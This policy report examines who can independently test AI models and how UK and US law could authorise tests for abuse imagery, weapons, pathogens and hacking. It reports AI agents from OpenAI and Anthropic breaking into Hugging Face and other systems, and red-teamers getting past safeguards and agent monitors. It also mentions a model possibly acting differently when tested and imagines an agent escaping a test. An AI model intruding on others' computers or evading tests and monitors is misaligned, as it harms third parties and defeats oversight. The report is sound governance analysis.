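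Officials have mostly asked questions, and nothing described here amounts to a finding that a company broke the law. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when a reporter asked whether any victim was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress accused Anthropic of withholding information they had asked for.

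### Who will report an unwelcome result?

Developers know their own models best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic's record is mixed. It told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, which a company determined to hide its failures would not have done. But it began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, when the earliest of the three cases was about three months old.

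Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth case, a break-in in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the company came across records of it in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A contractor is a separate company, but the developer is its customer. Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at a reported $450 million in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Irregular declined to say whether the same fault had affected any other clients. It may have been waiting to finish its investigation, or keeping client information confidential, as most contractors would. Even so, a ministry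 that relied on contractors to report problems might not learn of one until a client disclosed it.

Contractors can also get more than their share of the blame. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, though Anthropic added that it could have prevented its own cases by checking the connection or reading the logs more carefully.

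Nonprofits can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general account of the terms. METR did use about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

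OpenAI was generous in other ways, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for saying so, and any tester who needs a company's invitation will feel the same pressure.

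Critics thought the limits on the investigation went too far. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). A senator asked in a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) whether OpenAI had withheld any information from the investigators.

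METR publishes criticism of companies that give it access. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR found weak reasoning in several places. METR (2026) also warned that Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could tell it was being tested.

Independence does not guarantee good security, however. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models, through a flaw in an app that a researcher had put online. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but they could have accessed some sensitive model outputs. If those outputs had been abuse imagery, leaving them exposed would have been a serious failure even if nobody saw them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to improve its security, but a small child-protection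 charity might need to use another organisation's secure site.

State institutes don't need a developer's money, but they do need its cooperation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart. They received unfinished versions of Anthropic's safeguards, models with and without protection, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the scores that the filters gave to each attempt. With this access, the testers developed a way past the safeguards. In response, Anthropic redesigned them instead of adding a patch that would have blocked only that one attack.

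An outsider with an ordinary account would have had much more trouble finding the same flaw. But the access was voluntary, and Anthropic both reported its success and chose the examples. AISI's report on its own failed test is better evidence that a state institute will publish bad news, because the report embarrassed both the institute and two developers whose cooperation the institute needs.

AISI would have a different conflict of interest under the UK scheme for abuse-imagery testing. It belongs to the department of the Technology Secretary, who is expected to help choose the testers. If ministers authorised AISI, the same department would run the tests, set the conditions and decide what to do about a breach. An outside inspector would make that arrangement more credible.

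Academics usually have the most freedom to publish but the least access, except to open-weight models. Serious access can also be expensive, and few university groups could afford the $400,000 for six days' work in the Hugging Face investigation. Universities seem better suited to designing tests and checking other people's methods than to running every test themselves.

The type of organisation therefore matters less than who can end its access and who can stop it from publishing. UK ministers could require authorised testers to send their full results to the government as well as to the developer. They could also refuse to authorise anyone whose contract lets the developer withhold results. When a developer tests its own model, another authorised tester could repeat a sample of the tests.

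### What audit laws and embedded evaluators add

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents and to be able to run the models and analyse training data. Fortune's article goes further and calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

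The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission some of this power. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, and Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Appointed experts would therefore depend much less on the developer's goodwill than METR did. But the Act does not exempt them from criminal law, so they would need an exemption in national law to test whether a model would produce abuse imagery.

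Illinois SB 315 and two California bills can't protect testers from prosecution, whatever access they give auditors, because federal law would still apply. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, offered developers a defence against some civil claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models, but it would not have protected testers from prosecution. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. That could help with independence, but registration would not permit auditors to make illegal images.

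Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An agreement with METR that Anthropic announced that month gives some idea of what such access could involve. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

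This is much better access than six days on fixed dates, but a company can still decline to renew it. An embedded evaluator has permission to use the company's computers, which removes most of the risk under hacking law as long as the test stays on those computers. The evaluator has no protection if the model reaches an outside computer or produces abuse imagery.

Section 111 has the opposite weakness. It can protect a tester from prosecution but does not make a developer hand over a model, so an authorised charity would still need the developer to grant access unless the model's weights were public. Parliament could deal with both problems by requiring developers to give access to an authorised tester they had not chosen.

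## How far the abuse-imagery model carries over to other capabilities

A UK minister can remove most of a tester's legal risk in Britain by authorising a test for abuse imagery, because the main obstacle is a set of criminal offences to which Parliament has allowed a defence. Testers who want to know whether a model will help with weapons or hacking face other obstacles, some of which a minister cannot remove.

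### Where the harm lies

Kale and colleagues write that abuse imagery is the only kind of media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the US. They contrast it with government secrets and medical records, which the law also restricts. An official with the right clearance can read a classified document and a hospital can hold its patients' records, but an AI developer cannot get permission to generate abuse imagery.

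The harm also begins as soon as the image exists. Mai and colleagues describe generating a new image as revictimisation in itself, which secure storage can't undo. UK law is equally strict about realistic images of children who do not exist. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the reasons for these laws have widened from protecting the child in the photograph to public safety and the behaviour of offenders. An exception for testers therefore has to excuse making the image.

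A method for producing a toxin is dangerous only when the wrong person reads it, so the law needs to control access more than creation. In laboratory work the danger is the material, which can infect a careless but well-meaning scientist. A program that breaks into computers is harmless on the tester's own practice network, but running it against a hospital is a crime. Kale and colleagues point out that developers can lawfully write examples of malware and train models on them, and that leading companies do so. Child-safety testers can't build an equivalent collection.

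Pfefferkorn instead treats security research as a precedent for abuse-imagery testing. According to Newser's summary of her newspaper essay, she argues that the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers in 2022 only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and that Congress should not wait as long to act on abuse imagery. She is right that it is hard to tell testers from offenders in both areas of law. But a security researcher can often solve the problem by getting the computer owner's permission, and nobody can give that permission for a sexual image of a child.

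Fake intimate images of adults fall in between. An adult can consent to a tester making one, and Mai and colleagues list consenting adults among the substitutes that researchers use. Authorisation matters most where consent would invalidate the test, for instance if a developer wants to know whether its safeguards protect famous people who have not consented.

The government has already widened the UK scheme once, beyond abuse imagery to the grooming advice and adult material Hanson listed in his letter. That was fairly easy because the law on all of these punishes people for creating, holding or sharing content. Extending the scheme to weapons or hacking would be a much bigger change.

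### One laboratory and four tests

Suppose a US developer owns a London laboratory and has sent it an unreleased model that can write, draw and use software tools. The laboratory runs the model on its own computers and reports to its parent company in California. It wants to test whether the model can produce abuse imagery, help with nuclear weapons or pathogens, and exploit software. It has no authorisation under section 111, since nobody appears to have one yet.

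The first obstacle to abuse-imagery testing is legal. Typing the prompt may count as attempting an offence, and a successful output is an illegal image. Grading is comparatively easy because a reviewer can see what the image shows, though they can't always tell which offence it falls under. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer, told Mondaq that photorealistic images and obviously artificial ones come under different Acts, and that AI images increasingly fall between the two. This may matter less for an authorised tester, because section 112 lists offences under both Acts.

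Guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, and Mai and colleagues consider whether it could therefore be illegal to hold a model's weights. They doubt that weights are like a zip file, which stores each picture exactly. One study they cite found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. The London laboratory can probably keep an ordinary model without worrying about this, but if it retrained the model on real abuse imagery, it would want its authorisation to specify what happens to the weights afterwards.

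Finally, the laboratory has to report the results to its colleagues in California. If it sends them the images, that counts as distribution under UK law and receipt under US law. If it reports only that the safeguards failed in 12 of 1,000 attempts, it probably commits no further offence.

The laboratory can lawfully ask a model about nuclear weapons, but it can't grade the answers. A British weapons scientist could grade them, but the grades might themselves be secret. Even an ungraded transcript carries some risk, because possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence in the UK. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and a safety test seems to qualify, but the laboratory would have to rely on that defence after being charged. It is also unclear how far US secrecy law covers an answer that a model produced in London, but once the answer reaches the parent company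 in California, the company's lawyers will have to assume that the law applies.

The pathogen test stays lawful through more of its steps. The laboratory can ask questions, grade the replies and keep them, and it has to notify the Home Secretary only if it wants to try the advice on a listed organism. British export rules may apply if it sends a detailed method to California, and US export rules may also apply if an American expert corrects the method and sends it back. The laboratory's parent could then need a licence before the laboratory can read the corrected transcript.

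For software exploitation, the laboratory can let the model attack a practice network that the laboratory owns, and a program can score the attack by checking whether the model found a hidden file. The serious legal risk is that a mistake could let the model reach somebody else's computer. Reporting the results is a less obvious problem, because the export exclusion for disclosing software flaws covers a report to the people responsible for fixing the flaw. It may not cover sending a working attack to the parent company in California to show how capable the model is, since that company doesn't maintain the flawed software.

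| Test | Steps that may be unlawful | Who could permit them | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery | Prompting, and anything that creates, stores or sends an image | UK ministers for UK offences, once regulations exist; Congress for US federal offences | Whether the defence will cover retraining, and whether weights can count as images |
| Nuclear-weapon assistance | Storing a dangerous answer; sharing an answer or an expert's grade | The government that controls the secret; export officials for unclassified technology | Whether US secrecy law reaches an answer produced in London |
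| Pathogen assistance | Sending a detailed method abroad; growing a listed organism without notification | Export officials; the Home Office and laboratory regulators | Whether a model's answer counts as controlled technology |
| Software exploitation | Reaching another person's computer; sending a working attack abroad | The computer's owner; export officials | Who is liable when the model chooses the target |

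The abuse-imagery test is the only one for which a single authorisation could cover every British step. For the other tests, the laboratory would need permission from different people for different steps, and some steps would need no permission.

### Which parts of the UK scheme transfer

Several features of section 111 would be useful in any of these fields. The laboratory should name a person who answers for each test. Officials should be able to attach conditions, revise them as models improve and charge for inspections. There should also be rules on what testers may keep, although how long they may keep it will vary. A tester can delete an abuse image once a second reviewer has confirmed the score, but may need to keep the details of a software flaw until someone has fixed it.

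The power to withdraw an authorisation carries over less completely. If ministers withdraw one for abuse imagery, the police can seize the files and the former tester can no longer lawfully make more. But a tester who has learned a working weapon design will still know it after losing the authorisation. A scheme for dangerous information would therefore need secrecy duties that outlast the authorisation. It might also need heavier penalties. Under section 111, regulations can make the breach of a condition punishable only by a fine, which seems light if the breach shows a stranger how to make a toxin.

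The scheme's central legal mechanism is harder to apply to other capabilities. Section 111 works by removing criminal liability for listed offences, but the London laboratory's nuclear problem is mostly a lack of cleared experts and secure computers, which a legal defence would not supply.

A single minister is also a poor fit for overseeing tests of other capabilities. The Home Secretary and the Technology Secretary can reasonably share decisions about abuse imagery, but they have no special knowledge of enrichment or virology. Parliament could appoint a specialist regulator instead, using section 110 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as a model. That section, on age and consent checks for online pornography, lets ministers give a regulator powers to demand information and impose penalties, and provide for appeals. Section 111 mentions neither a regulator nor appeals. That may be tolerable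 for a handful of abuse-imagery testers, but a scheme that decided which companies could test for every major hazard would need a regulator and a right of appeal.

The comparison below covers three ways of organising a wider scheme. They are sketches made for this report, though each draws on published proposals for particular fields.

### A general authorisation statute

Parliament could let ministers authorise tests for any prohibited capability and add new fields by regulation. This would suit the London laboratory, which could make one application, pass one inspection and follow one set of storage rules for its model. Ministers could also respond quickly to an unforeseen danger. Legislating field by field is slow, as the wait for section 111's regulations shows.

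ITPro reports that in July 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, backed a similar but smaller scheme, a "sandbox" that would give innovators time-limited flexibility from parts of data protection law to test ideas. This would need a change in the law, but it is manageable because one regulator already oversees the rules it would relax.

Ministers running a general testing scheme, by contrast, could not waive US secrecy or export law, or consent on behalf of a company whose computers a model attacks by accident. Parliament could in theory take away a British computer owner's right to object, but MPs are unlikely to vote to let a stranger's AI agent break into a hospital's computers for research. The statute would therefore promise a single permission for testing but provide only part of it. It would also give ministers an unusually wide power to set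 aside the criminal law for companies of their choice, and simpler paperwork is a weak justification for that.

### Separate schemes for each field

Parliament and Congress could instead write a separate scheme for each hazard, run by people who understand it. Most published proposals take this form. Kale and colleagues want governments to create routes for vetted institutions to carry out "scoped, secure evaluation" of whether models can produce abuse imagery, and warn that this would need careful governance to prevent leaks, misuse and harmful exposure. Pfefferkorn's safe harbour also covers only abuse imagery. Zhang and Henderson want published thresholds for nuclear risk.

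The main advantage of separate schemes is that each can address the step that causes trouble, without having to resemble section 111. A nuclear scheme can provide cleared graders, and an export scheme can let testers report to a foreign institute.

But a model's actions can span several fields, so the schemes could leave gaps or contradict each other. Suppose an AI agent escapes during the London laboratory's authorised test for abuse imagery and breaks into another company's server. The authorisation may require the laboratory to delete the images and logs within days, while the police investigating the break-in want everything preserved. Officials could write rules for this case in advance, but only if they foresaw it.

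Separate schemes also favour large companies, which can employ a specialist for each application. And when a new dangerous capability appears, testers have to wait for legislation.

### Tiers of permission

A tiered law would match the permission to the danger of the test. It might have three levels:

1. A safe harbour would protect anyone who follows published rules for low-risk tests, such as written questions about pathogens, attacks on the tester's own isolated network, and image tests that use lawful content.
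2. Named testers would need authorisation to generate abuse imagery or to retrain a model on especially dangerous data.
3. Government scientists would run the tests that need secret knowledge, such as grading a weapon design.

Proposals for the first level already exist. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asks companies for a legal promise that, according to its authors' summary, resembles an earlier proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute to protect research on social media platforms.

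A tiered system would let a government concentrate its scarce officials and cleared scientists on the few tests that could do serious damage. Most tests are low-risk, and vetting every one would leave less time for the dangerous ones.

Testers have to choose a tier before they know the result. A routine question about food poisoning might produce an unexpectedly good method for making a toxin, leaving the tester holding something that belonged in a higher tier. An ambitious tester might also describe a risky test as routine to avoid the wait.

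The law could handle accidents by setting a deadline for handing over the output, like the one for hospitals that find a select agent. A tester who met the deadline would keep the safe harbour. Dishonest labelling is harder to prevent. It would help to define the tiers by what the tester does, such as retraining the model or switching off its safeguards, because an inspector can check that more easily than what the tester expected to find.

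With those rules, tiers look like the best of the three designs. Only the first tier would work in roughly the same way across fields, and the upper tiers would still need separate schemes run by specialists. The government could offer one place to apply, so that a small charity wouldn't have to work out which department to approach, but each department would decide on its own part.

None of these designs would protect the London laboratory's colleagues in California.

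### Recognising another country's testers

Section 111 does not require testers to be British, so the UK could authorise an American organisation if the regulations existed. The US has no exemption of its own under which it could authorise a British organisation.

Even with laws in both countries, automatic recognition would be difficult because the two countries forbid different images. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses this difference for forensic investigators. The US Constitution may protect a realistic picture of an imaginary child if it isn't obscene, but the same picture is illegal in England. A permit written around US offences could therefore leave its holder open to prosecution in England.

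Governments could more easily recognise each other's checks. If the Home Office had inspected the London laboratory's computers and vetted its staff, US officials could accept those checks and decide only whether to grant their own permission. This would save the laboratory a second inspection without letting one country suspend another's criminal law.

Changing the law in two countries would be enough to start with. The UK's AI minister says only Britain and the US get access to frontier models before release, according to ITPro, which also reports that Australia has copied the voluntary British approach. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a US-led global framework for testing frontier models. Under such a framework, countries could agree fairly quickly on how to run and score tests, but each would have to change its own law to give anyone immunity from prosecution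 there.

Until then, testers can leave the dangerous material where it is. Kale and colleagues explain that reporting hotlines already give some outside institutions limited, secure access to abuse imagery for building detection tools. Similarly, an authorised laboratory in London could test a fix that its parent company wrote in California and send back the new failure rate, without any image crossing the Atlantic. This approach works less well for dangerous methods, since engineers may need to read the model's answer to understand what went wrong.

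### Testers who need no authorisation

Section 111 creates a defence and does not ban anything, so a researcher who asks a model lawful questions will need no more permission than before. An official list of testers could still make researchers who are not on it look suspicious.

AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". A developer that notices an unfamiliar tester probing its image filters might reasonably ask why the tester isn't authorised. Outside researchers already struggle to get access from developers, and a government list of authorised testers would give companies a respectable reason to refuse them.

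The list could also weaken the crime-prevention defence, which anyone charged with the UK's image-generator offence can raise. A prosecutor could ask why a genuine tester had not applied for authorisation. The defendant may have a good answer, such as a fee they couldn't afford, but the question would be uncomfortable to face in front of a jury.

Losing these outsiders would matter because developers publish little evidence of their own testing. Kale and colleagues examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the documents for two versions of OpenAI's Sora reported any evaluation for abuse imagery. Some of the other developers may have tested without saying so, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

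But a clear scheme might help unauthorised researchers by showing what the criminal law does not prohibit. At present a cautious university may refuse any project that mentions child safety. It might approve a study using lawful images if official guidance said such work needed no authorisation.

Ministers could publish that guidance with the regulations and include examples of tests that anyone may still run. They could also state in the regulations that the lack of an authorisation is not evidence of bad faith. Developers could still close a researcher's account, but they could no longer claim that they were legally expected to.
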